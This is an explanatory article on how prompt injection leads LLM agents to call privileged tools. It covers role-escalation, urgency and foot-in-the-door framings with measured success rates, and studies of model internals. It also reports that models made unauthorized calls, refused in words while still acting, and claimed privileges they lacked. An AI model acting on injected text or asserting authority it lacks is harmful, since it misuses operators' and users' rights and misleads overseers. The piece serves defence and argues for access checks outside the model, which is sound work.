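# Prompt injection as a route to privileged tool execution in LLM agents

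## Tools, callers and permissions in an LLM agent

An LLM agent is a language model connected to software that lets it call tools, usually over several steps. A tool can do anything a program can, such as look up an order or change a configuration. Many agents have at least one privileged tool, which only some of the agent's users are authorized to trigger. Prompt injection is text meant to make a model depart from its operator's or user's instructions. If the software runs whatever tool the model picks, someone can use prompt injection to trigger a privileged action they are not authorized to take.

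Computer security researchers had named the general form of this problem by 1988, and most of the vocabulary for dealing with it comes from their field.

### One request through the loop

For example, a web shop might have a support agent with two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds. Customers reach the agent through the shop's website. Support staff use the same agent, which is why it has the refund tool. A customer signs in and asks where a parcel is.

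The software around the model, called the runtime, first builds the model's input by joining the instructions of the operator (here the shop), a description of each tool, the customer's message and, later in the conversation, the results of earlier tool calls. Each tool description gives the tool's name, a sentence or two on what it is for, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments and their types. These descriptions are text, like the rest of the input. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that they go into the system message, the part of the input that also carries the operator's instructions.

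The model then produces a tool call, a short piece of structured output that names the order-lookup tool and gives an order number as its argument. The call is only a request until software executes it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The runtime reads the call, logs in to the order database with the shop's credentials, fetches the record and sends it to the model along with everything that came before. The model either answers the customer or makes another call, and the runtime repeats the cycle until the model responds without a tool call.

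The customer has no account on the order database, but the runtime does, and in a simple set-up that account can read every order in the shop. The model's input also grows, because each round resends the conversation so far. A document that the agent fetched in its second step is therefore still in the input when the model picks a tool in its ninth. In Anthropic's format, the application returns the results of tools that it runs in a message with the user's role, though in a block marked as a tool result.

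Most tools run in the developer's own application, as in the shop. Anthropic runs a few, including web search, on its own servers, and the application usually learns of a call to one of these only after it has run. The developer can leave such a tool switched off but can't refuse a particular call before it runs.

### Available, chosen, entitled

The refund tool was available throughout the parcel conversation because it was in the model's input, but the model did not choose it and the customer was not entitled to it. Availability, choice and entitlement are separate facts, and different parties determine them.

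The developer controls which tools are available to the model. OpenAI lets a developer send the full list of tools but restrict a given request to some of them. Its guide describes this as a way to reduce costs, because an unchanged list is cheaper to process again. By default, the model chooses among the available tools, but the developer can force a particular tool or forbid all of them. The developer can also turn on a strict mode, which guarantees that a call fits the tool's schema. This guarantee covers only the call's form, so a refund call with a valid order number and amount fits the schema regardless of who asked for it.

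Entitlement to run a tool depends on the caller, the authenticated person or program the agent is working for. The access decision is whether this caller may run this tool with these arguments now. Nothing in the loop described so far makes that decision. OpenAI's sample code compares the name in the model's call with the name of its only tool and runs the function if they match. The sample tool returns a horoscope, so there is nothing to protect. Anthropic offers a "tool runner" that also executes tools automatically when the model calls them. A refund function in such a loop, with no check of its own, will issue a refund to anyone whose words lead the model to call it.

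### The vocabulary of access control

NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often before allowing access. The customer authenticates by signing in.

Authorization concerns what a party may do. NIST's *authorization* entry gathers more than a dozen definitions from different publications. Some define it as the right itself, others as the process of verifying that someone has approved a requested action for a specific entity. A shop can have clear rules about refunds but no code that applies them. A permission check is that code, an ordinary program outside the model that makes the access decision. It relies on trusted facts, such as the identity attached to a signed-in session, and not on someone's claim in the chat to be the manager.

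There are two common ways to write the rules. Role-based access control gives permissions to roles and roles to people: support staff may issue refunds, customers may not. If $R(c)$ is the set of roles that caller $c$ holds and $P(r)$ is the set of tools open to role $r$, the check passes for tool $t$ when

$$t \in P(r) \text{ for some } r \in R(c).$$

This rule does not consider the arguments of the call. Customers may look up only their own orders, but a rule that checks only the tool's name lets any customer read any order. Attribute-based access control also considers facts such as whose order it is, how large the refund is or what time it is. Such a rule might let staff refund up to 100 euros on orders from their own region. Real systems often combine the two kinds of rule. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft by Booth, Fisher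 and colleagues (2026), lists an attribute-based standard, Next Generation Access Control, among the candidates for agents. It represents users, objects, attributes and classes of policy in a single graph.

Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes least privilege as limiting access rights to what a specific task needs. For the parcel question, that would mean a database account confined to one customer's orders and no refund tool. But nobody knows in advance every task an agent will get, and Booth and colleagues ask their readers how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

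### The Model Context Protocol

Developers often connect an agent to tools that someone else wrote and runs, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The US National Security Agency calls it the de facto standard in its guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). In a July 2026 release post, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

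An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client in the runtime uses them. The client sends a "tools/list" request and receives the tools' names, descriptions and schemas, which the runtime places in the model's input. When the model picks a tool, the client sends "tools/call" with the name and arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns a result. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes this design as "model-controlled". It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny calls. Servers must implement access controls, and they may tailor the tool list to the credentials on the request so that callers see only the tools they are allowed to use.

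MCP uses OAuth for those credentials. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a user authorize one program to act at another on the user's behalf. The client presents an access token that carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "files:read". The server returns error 401 if the token is missing or invalid, and error 403 if the token is valid but lacks the necessary scope. After a 403, the client can request a token with broader scope. The two codes roughly correspond to failures of authentication and authorization, respectively.

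Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, however, which fits poorly with the demand for access controls. In May 2026 the NSA reported that many implementations omitted authentication and that those with it often did not enforce role-based access. The July version, published after that report, kept authorization optional.

Even a correctly implemented server can base its permission checks only on the token it receives. The specification distinguishes clients that act for a user from clients that act on their own behalf. If the shop's runtime is the second kind and uses its own single token for every user, the server can confirm that the runtime may issue refunds but cannot tell whether the request came from a customer or a manager.

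### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code) in a directory named SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to keep a file in SYSX with statistics on which language features people used, so it gave the compiler a "home files license", a permission to write files in its own directory.

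The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a license to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did and used that right on the user's behalf. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its invoker and its license, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Making the compiler refuse every file in another directory would have blocked legitimate output, and a special rule for BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. The code was correct when written and became wrong when the compiler got its license. A new system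 call then let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to write to it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, so a user without a capability for BILL could not select it as the output file.

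An agent with broad credentials is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. The runtime's database account corresponds to the compiler's license. The caller supplies an order number in plain words, and the database checks only the account's permissions. The security company Quarkslab built a medical assistant to demonstrate this. Its record-lookup tool queried the database with a patient number supplied by the model. The researchers signed in as one patient, asked for another patient's history by number, and got it. The Model Context Protocol specification gives a warning similar to Hardy's about identifiers that a server issues, such as one for a shopping basket. It states that "a handle is a name, not a capability" and advises servers with authentication to check the caller's authorization for the handle on every call.

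An agent is more exposed than Tymshare's compiler, whose program was fixed and whose user controlled only a file name. In an agent, text influences both which tool runs and what arguments it receives, and some of that text comes from people who never signed in.

A confused deputy is a program induced to use its authority on behalf of a party that has less. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* can mislead readers because it uses the term only for a flaw in certain proxy servers that lets an attacker exploit consent the user gave earlier. Governments have also addressed the broader problem. Joint guidance from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies lists privilege escalation among the risks of agents and, according to TechInformed, also describes a confused-deputy scenario.

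### Two kinds of injection, two kinds of caller

Prompt injection is direct if the caller types it and indirect if it arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email, a tool result or a tool description. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that also had access to WhatsApp, and the server's tool descriptions manipulated the client into exposing messages. Indirect injection is possible because instructions and content are not firmly separated when they reach the model. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*.

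How injected text reaches an agent does not determine what the person behind it is entitled to access. Quarkslab's researchers added a sentence to their assistant's instructions limiting it to the signed-in patient's records, and a plain request for another patient's record stopped working. They then put an instruction inside a file, gave the file to the assistant and got the record. This injection was indirect, but the person behind it was still the signed-in caller, who had no right to the record.

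A caller without permission for a privileged action may try to get the agent to perform it. For example, a shop's customer might persuade the agent to issue a refund that only staff are allowed to issue. A permission check can refuse the refund using only the caller's identity, the tool, the arguments and the rule, without interpreting the conversation or detecting an attack.

It is a different matter when the caller has the right and the agent reads hostile text that someone else wrote. A member of the support staff asks for a summary of the day's complaints, and one complaint contains text meant to set off a refund. The resulting call goes out in the staff member's session. The identity is genuine, the role is the right one and the amount is under the limit, so the check passes. The staff member never wanted the refund, but that is not among the facts the check consults. (Had the text pushed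 the agent towards something the staff member may not do, the check would have refused it, just as it refuses the customer.)

The damage depends on what the agent can do with its caller's rights. The NSA gives the example of the MCP server for GitHub, where the user grants the tools blanket access to act on their behalf. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private repositories and publish what they found in public ones, without the user's knowledge and without exceeding the access granted.

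## How an adversarial prompt leads the model to a privileged tool

A customer can persuade a shop's support agent to issue a refund that only staff may issue, even if no component malfunctions. The model selects a tool that fits the text in its input, and the runtime executes the call as its code specifies.

### From a message to an executed call

When the customer signs in, the shop's website creates a session that records who they are. The model has no access to that record. Its input is text, which includes the customer's rights only if the developer adds them, for example with a line in the operator's instructions stating that the current user is a customer. The model receives that line as the same kind of text as a chat message in which the customer falsely claims to be a manager.

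Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, put the problem formally. For an action $a$, let $\mathrm{auth}(a)$ be the authority that the action exercises and $A$ the authority that the user granted. The action is over-privileged when

$$\mathrm{auth}(a) \not\subseteq A.$$

A filter can look for defamation in a model's output because a defamatory paragraph does the same harm whoever asked for it. But a refund call is the same string whether a manager or a customer prompted it, and Li and Zhao correctly conclude that no function of the output can tell a permitted action from a forbidden one. They also treat the caller's rights, $A$, as absent from everything the model reads, which is too strong because a developer can describe those rights in the input. The model then weighs that description against the other text in its input.

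Model developers do try to give some text more weight than other text. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) sets out the ranking as

$$\text{system} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{history} \succ \text{tool},$$

so the operator's instructions outrank the user's message, and tool results come last. This ranks channels, and the customer and the manager write in the same channel. A model that applied the ranking perfectly would still give them equal weight unless the operator's instructions distinguished between them. Nor does the channel settle what a piece of text is for. In one of the paper's examples, an email returned by a tool is plain data in one conversation, while in another the identical email implies a directive to share confidential project details.

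The model then has to pick a tool. According to *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026), developers commonly treat this as a matter of relevance and show the model the tools whose names, descriptions or schemas most closely match the request. This matching ignores whether the caller is allowed to use a tool, and changes to the wording of the request or the tool's text can affect the result. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that some edits to a tool's description raised its use up to tenfold in GPT-4.1 and in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. An outside caller can rarely edit descriptions but does write the request. A request that makes the refund tool look like the way to finish the task will also make that tool count as relevant.

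The result is a well-formed call, but that doesn't show that the caller is entitled to make it. According to the survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), permission can depend on the caller's authority, the scope of the task, and limits on data and time.

A refusal in the model's text offers no protection either, because the runtime executes the tool calls regardless of the accompanying message to the user. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) gives an example in which an agent refused a harmful request in words but made the unsafe tool calls anyway.

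### Families of framing

Researchers have described several ways of wording a request so that a privileged tool looks like the proper choice:

- The request presents the privileged tool as necessary for a correct answer, as in the Failure Atlas experiment below.
- The caller claims a rank that would carry the permission, which Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, calls role escalation.
- The caller claims an approval, an emergency or a special exception. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes urgency and exceptions among its override attempts.
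- The request implies the privileged action without naming it, another of Uppala's categories.
- A harmless request comes first and the privileged one follows, a pattern that *Breaking ReAct Agents* (2024) borrowed from the "foot in the door" technique in psychology.

Uppala ran 50 tasks in each of four categories: role escalation, implied actions, harmless first steps, and plain requests that name the unauthorized operation. The models had to call a tool, with no access rules in their input. Llama 3.1 8B picked an unauthorized tool in 84% of the role-escalation tasks, 82% of the implied-action tasks, 62% of the plain requests and 36% of the tasks with a harmless first step. Qwen 2.5 7B ranged from 34% for harmless first steps to 56% for role escalation. Because no tool was marked as off limits, these figures reflect how strongly each request pointed towards the tool and can't show a model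 overriding a rule. Each category also had its own tasks, which may account for some of the gaps.

The low figure for harmless first steps is compatible with the finding in *Breaking ReAct Agents* that adding an innocuous request nearly doubled the success of an indirect injection. That paper compared attacks with and without the first step, whereas Uppala compared different sets of tasks.

Kim tested 52 harmful requests, each in six Korean forms that differed only in a fixed opening, and ran every form three times on Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Urgent wording produced the most unsafe tool use in all three models, at 5.8%, 10.3% and 15.4% of runs respectively, compared with 0%, 1.9% and 5.1% for neutral wording. Claims of authority had less effect, producing unsafe tool use in 1.9% of runs on the smallest model and no more than neutral wording did on the largest.

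The urgent opening also contained a cue to skip procedural checks. Kim removed that cue and compared the result with neutral openings of similar length. The urgent opening still came out higher in each model, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The agent's input also included a label naming the form of the request, so more than the wording varied. This evidence makes an effect of urgency plausible but does not establish it. The contrast with text-only testing is clearer, since Kim scored no replies as unsafe for any form of request when the same models had no tools.

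Experiments outside tool use help explain why a claimed rank might work. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), descriptions of credentials and expertise produced a 6% asymmetry, small enough to be chance (p = 0.23). Telling the model explicitly that it was the junior party and should give weight to its senior partner's judgment had a stronger effect. The paper interprets this statement as an instruction about which source to favour.

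Zeng (*Who is In Charge?*, 2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of incompatible demands, such as a minimum and a maximum length, and estimated how much each demand contributed to the first token of the answer. When one demand came from the operator and the other from the user, the operator's contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts. When both were in the user's message and one was presented as backed by a majority of professionals, that one prevailed on the same measure in 71% of prompts.

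The model can also put a claimed approval into the tool call itself. Some tools take an approval ticket as an argument, which the model fills in like any other. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) counts a call as a violation if a required approval field is missing, is empty or holds a value that asserts a bypass. If the runtime accepts any non-empty string in that field, the model can make up an approval and the call will pass the check.

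### What happens inside the model

Several groups have examined the internals of open-weight models to find out why such text works. They mainly use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) to predict a label such as "user text" or "tool output". A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information needed to predict the label. To learn whether that information affects the model's behaviour, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

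In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes on identical web text wrapped in each role's markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then marked real user messages as tool output. Across four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes still gave these messages a 76–88% probability of being user text, which means the wording outweighed the tool markers.

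They then hid the same malicious command in web pages, using 212 different templates for the surrounding text. Over 1,000 attempts, agents carried out the command 2% of the time where the probe's user score was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This result is a correlation, since the templates may have changed more than the score, but it held after controlling for the role each template declared. In another experiment, which comes closer to a causal test, they reworded a different kind of injected text to remove its imitated style while keeping its argument, and attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

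Role confusion explains indirect injection better than it explains the case of the shop's customer. A customer who types a refund request is the user, so a model that treats the message as user text has identified its source correctly. The conflict here is between the operator's rule and the user's request.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, measured that conflict with 41 pairs of incompatible demands, such as JSON against plain prose. Llama 3.1 8B followed the operator in 10% of conflicts, and the highest rate among the eight models was 96%. A probe predicted which side would win in Llama with 97% accuracy, while a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts reached 80%. Adding a suitable vector to the activations raised compliance with the operator from 13% to 53% on a subset of four conflicts. All of the demands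 concern format and style, and the paper leaves open whether the results extend to safety-critical rules.

A fine-tuned model can appear to distinguish between roles when it has learned something else. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained Llama 3 8B to treat the operator's text as instructions and the user's text as data. When they swapped the two texts, the output hardly changed, because the model had learned to follow certain types of task wherever they appeared. After adding training examples to correct this, they found that the model also relied on an instruction's distance from the start of the text. In one test attack, placing a few generic sentences before the key instruction cut the model's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Shifting only the tokens' position numbers also weakened the instruction's effect.

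Other measurements show that a model can have the right information and still act against it. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models the same command in two roles, once to execute and once to summarize. Their probes distinguished the two roles in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with a score of about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when quotation marks were a misleading cue. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' results, because the user stated what to do with the command and nothing imitated a trusted source.

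Yu and colleagues then edited Qwen's activations along the direction that separates instructions from data. The edit changed the model's choice between a weather tool and a calculator in 82–98% of cases at layers 18 to 22, but never at layers 8 to 16. They caution that sensitivity to an edit does not establish how an unedited model chooses a tool.

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between the layers where an attack can be detected and the later layers that affect whether the model complies. They studied five models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, a probe could detect an attack from the first layer. Replacing the activations with an average from runs in which the model resisted made little difference before layer 19, but at layer 24 it prevented compliance in about nine in ten of the runs where the model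 would otherwise have complied. On two public sets of more varied prompts, the peak effect fell to about 12%. In the main test on indirect injection, a random vector worked as well as the real average, so the evidence is mostly about direct attacks with fairly uniform wording.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the better evidence for indirect injection. They trained probes on eight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The probes scored 0.93 to 0.98 on attacks, instructions and tasks absent from their training. Yet in difficult tests, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 47.2% of the time. The success rate fell to 2.9% when a high probe score triggered a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning.

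A model's explicit verdict on an action may have little influence on what it does next. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 24 to 32 billion parameters in a simulated workspace, using actions that were technically possible but against policy. In some cases a model answered that the action should be blocked and still rated it above the alternatives as the next step. Edits to the activations that reliably pushed the verdict towards "block" had only 1.0–3.6% as much effect on the choice of action as edits aimed at the action itself. The researchers scored preferences among listed calls and did not measure how often an agent would execute one. The result is still a reason not to use the model's verdict on a call as the access decision, even when that verdict is correct.

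Some explanations in this literature have not been tested this way. Uppala attributes unauthorized choices to "semantic pressure", a competition between following instructions and picking the most relevant tool. That fits the evidence on relevance, but Uppala did not vary a tool's relevance while holding everything else constant. Uppala also suggests that training on human feedback makes models defer to claimed rank, but did not compare models with and without such training. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that prompt formats mark roles too weakly. This has some support, since widening the gap between the position numbers of operator and user text improved the separation of roles.

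### The Failure Atlas experiment

The Failure Atlas is an online collection of agent failures, each with a small reproduction. Its entry FM-008, Failuresmith's *Tool authority escalation via prompt injection*, was still a draft in March 2026. The entry describes an agent with two tools, one that searches public documents and one that reads a sensitive configuration file containing fake data.

The runtime offered both tools to a standard user and executed whatever call the model produced. Failuresmith tested three adversarial prompts that presented inspecting internal settings as necessary for a correct answer. The tests used the 7-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of qwen2.5-coder, an open-weight model for programming, without an agent framework, so that the path from model to tool would be easy to follow. Failuresmith then repeated the experiment with a permission check in front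 of the tools.

| Model | Sensitive tool ran, no check | Exact 95% interval | Sensitive tool ran, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen2.5-coder 7B | 3 of 3 | 29–100% | 0 of 3 |
| qwen2.5-coder 1.5B | 1 of 3 | 1–91% | 0 of 3 |

Failuresmith prints an example call in which the sensitive tool's name appears next to the request class "standard_user". The runtime already had the information needed to refuse the call, but no code checked whether that class was allowed to use the tool.

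The intervals in the table show how little three runs can establish about a rate. An exact interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, leaves out any underlying rate that would give a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. For three successes in three runs, the lower end is the solution of

$$p^3 = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.29.$$

The 7B model's true rate could therefore be under a third or close to 100%. Raising the lower end of the interval to 90% would take about 35 successes in a row. *Mind the GAP* (2026) has a larger sample and a narrower interval. Among GPT-5.2's runs with at least one tool call under neutral instructions, 11% were safe, with an exact interval of 9–14%.

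Even the wide intervals for FM-008 understate the uncertainty, because they treat the prompts as independent draws from a larger population. Failuresmith chose three prompts that share one framing, so the results don't cover prompts that claim rank or an emergency. The table also has no row for ordinary requests. One of the entry's tests checks that a benign request leads to the document search, but it doesn't provide a rate to compare with the adversarial one.

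It is tempting to read the table as evidence that the larger model is easier to steer. Fisher's exact test asks how often a split this uneven would arise if the model made no difference. The sensitive tool ran in four of the six runs, and the probability that all three of the 7B model's runs would be among those four is

$$\frac{\binom{3}{3}\binom{3}{1}}{\binom{6}{4}} = \frac{3}{15} = 0.2.$$

The opposite split is just as likely, so the two-sided p is 0.4. With three runs per model, even a three-to-zero split would give p = 0.1, so the experiment could not have detected an effect of model size at the usual 5% level.

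A design without a permission check assumes that the model will reliably avoid using sensitive tools on behalf of people who lack the right. A single unauthorized read, even from one run, is enough to refute that assumption. Failuresmith extends the finding to MCP runtimes, agents built with LangChain and other systems that execute the model's choice without a separate check. The experiment included none of these. Their shared structure is a good reason to think the failure can happen there, but it doesn't show how often.

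The check in Failuresmith's *Explicit Tool Authorization Boundary* is a small case of role-based access control. The developer labels each tool public or sensitive and lists the tools open to each class of request, such as "standard_user" or "privileged_diagnostic". Before running a tool, the runtime checks whether the list allows it for that class of request. If not, the runtime skips the call, returns a refusal and logs the class, the tool and the reason. The model can still request the configuration file, but the runtime no longer reads it.

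Unlike the other counts, the zeros in the last column therefore follow from the code, which does not reach the sensitive function for a standard user, whatever call the model produces. This does not depend on how many prompts are tested. Treated only as a sample, zero out of three would be compatible with a true rate as high as 71%. The test runs can still reveal a mistake in how the tool is connected, such as a second path to it that bypasses the check.

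The guarantee depends on accurate tool labels and suitable request classes. Failuresmith notes that a developer may misclassify a tool, that broad request classes may not fit legitimate work, and that a "safe" tool may give indirect access to something sensitive. For example, if the public document search also indexed the configuration file, a standard user could read the settings through a tool that the check allows.

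## The case for deciding access outside the model

The permission check in the Failure Atlas experiment blocked access to the sensitive tool without reading any of the prompts, so their persuasiveness made no difference. This is also the basis of the general argument for deciding access in ordinary code.

### What persuasion can reach

The model's choice is a function of its input,

$$(t, x) = M(c),$$

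where $c$ is the context, $t$ the tool and $x$ the arguments. The context holds the caller's message and everything the agent has read so far, so an attacker can write part of it. A permission check is a second function,

$$P(u, t, x, s) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\},$$

where $u$ is the authenticated caller and $s$ is trusted state, meaning facts from the developer's own systems, such as who placed an order and how much of it the shop has already refunded. The runtime executes the call only when $P$ allows it.

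The check $P$ does not take the context $c$ as an input. Text in $c$ can change $t$ and $x$, but $u$ comes from the signed-in session and $s$ comes from databases. A customer who convinces the model that they are a manager is still checked as a customer. If the rule denies customers the refund tool whatever the arguments, the refund will not run for any $c$, including prompts that nobody has written yet. Testing $M$ cannot show this, because a test covers only the prompts in it. The claim also holds if the model changes.

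The same check also catches ordinary mistakes by the model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that some tools in the customer-service benchmarks τ-bench and τ²-bench carry out any well-formed change, even one that the written policy forbids. The policy is only a document that the model is instructed to follow, so if the model misapplies it and requests a forbidden change, these tools make the change without raising an error.

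The arguments still need checking because the model writes them. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, includes a rule written in Cedar, AWS's language for access rules. The rule gives bulk discounts to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, but the quantity comes from the model's call. The rule rejects a quantity of 40, but the model can write 50 for an order of 12. If the tool then sells 50 items, this does no harm because the check and the sale use the same number. If the tool only applies a discount to an existing order, the check should look up the real quantity in $s$.

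Sometimes the arguments omit the relevant fact. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) describes an agent that cancels a computing job by its identifier. The command contains only the identifier, so a check that reads only the command can't determine who owns the job. The owner may appear only in the output of earlier queries.

The checkers in that paper are language models, unlike $P$. A checker that reads the conversation takes $c$ as an input again, so an attacker can try to persuade it too. Even a correct judgment may not block an action. In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex gave low authorization ratings to 76 of 84 actions outside the permitted scope, but the final decision also depended on how risky each action looked.

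### A refund with a role and a limit

Suppose the shop lets support staff refund up to 100 euros per call, and never more in total than the customer paid. If the call asks for amount $a$ on order $o$, the check allows it exactly when

$$\text{role}(u) = \text{staff} \;\wedge\; 0 < a \le 100 \;\wedge\; r(o) + a \le p(o).$$

Here $p(o)$ is what the customer paid for the order and $r(o)$ is what the shop has already refunded. Both come from the shop's database. The order in this example cost 80 euros, and the shop has refunded none of it.

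| Caller | Call the model makes | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Refund 30 euros | Deny | Wrong role |
| Customer who claims in the chat to be a manager | Refund 30 euros | Deny | Wrong role; the claim is not an input |
| Staff member | Refund 150 euros | Deny | Over the limit per call |
| Staff member | Refund 30 euros | Allow | All three conditions hold |
| Staff member, an hour later | Refund 60 euros | Deny | 30 + 60 is more than 80 |

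A limit on each call would not have stopped the 60-euro refund, or any number of further refunds like it. Checking the running total stops them, provided the shop updates the total before it decides on the next call. Otherwise two simultaneous refunds could both pass. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limits on accumulated effects among the main unsolved problems in the field.

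The lower bound on $a$ is easy to forget. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule that lets only a user named John process refunds, and only for amounts below 500 dollars. The rule has no lower bound, so a negative amount would satisfy it unless the tool rejects such values. The accompanying text also sets the limit at "$500 or less", but the rule does not permit a refund of exactly 500 dollars.

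### An inherently confusable deputy

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection at its source. If he is right, access checks outside the model matter more.

In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field intended for data, such as a name. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the data separately so that the database engine can never interpret it as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models. A database engine processes instructions and data differently, while a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Training a model to favour instructions, or marking which text is data, imposes a distinction on a technology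 that doesn't inherently have one.

David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A developer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, as Tymshare tried to do with its compiler, but can only reduce the risk and impact with a model. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools, ask what the worst result would be, and constrain the agent's actions with deterministic safeguards outside the model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. David C also endorses a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text should drop to that party's privileges.

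The claim that trained models make "no distinction" between instructions and data is too strong, since Yu and colleagues' probes could tell the two apart. But having that information does not stop a model from following instructions in data, whereas a parameterised query prevents data from becoming a command. The NCSC's argument depends only on the weaker claim that nothing in current models enforces the boundary, and the evidence on their internals supports that.

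### Privileges that nobody granted

*HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) examines how often models claim privileges they don't have, which bears on whether a model's own explanation can serve as evidence of authority. The researchers gave 16 models six tools. Five of the tools had risky parameters that the documentation left out but the server would accept, such as one that switches off the sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). Four phrasings of each task and two sets of operator instructions made 768 cases.

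In six of those cases, or 0.78%, the model put a risky hidden parameter into its call. In 66%, the accompanying text claimed or implied such a privilege. When asked to run code outside the sandbox, for example, Llama 3.1 8B made a call with only the documented parameter but wrote that the code would run outside the sandbox. A real server would have run it inside.

The 66% does not measure how often models invent authority unprompted, because some tasks requested the forbidden capability outright and one set of instructions encouraged the model to attempt it with the tool anyway. The keyword filter and the second model that judged the replies could mark a reply as unsafe even if it only echoed such a request. There was no attacker, and no server executed the calls. However, stricter instructions to use only documented parameters did not lower the rate, which was 67% with them and 65% without.

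An access decision shouldn't rely on the text, because it so easily failed to match the actual privilege. A statement that the caller has approval, or that the agent has elevated rights, is more output from $M$ and should not be part of $u$ or $s$. The six calls with hidden parameters, all from Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models, are also a reason for a check to refuse any argument that the policy doesn't name.

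### Repeated attempts

Suppose training and careful instructions reduce a model's failures to 4% of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.04$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 34% for ten attempts and 87% for fifty. Seventeen attempts give the attacker even odds. To keep the chance below 5% over fifty attempts, the shop would need a model that fails about once in a thousand attempts.

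Real attempts are not fully independent. The 4% may be an average over many phrasings, a few of which nearly always work while the rest nearly always fail. Repeating a failed phrasing then gains little, and the attacker has to find new ones. But an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. Defenders can also reduce $n$. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls in the logs may reveal them early. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guide from a software security nonprofit, recommends limiting how many actions an agent can take in a given time.

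Whether a failure rate of a few percent is acceptable depends on the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* accepts such a rate for content quality but not for irreversible actions, because the attacker can retry.

Retrying doesn't help an attacker get past a deterministic check. The customer's fiftieth refund call gets the same answer as the first, as long as the caller and the trusted state are the same. The drawback is that anyone who finds a flaw in the check can exploit it every time.

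### Checking the list and checking the call

A system can apply permissions when it lists tools for the model and again when the model calls one. *Agentao* (2026), which describes an agent runtime, calls these steps registration and authorization, and treats only authorization as the enforcement boundary.

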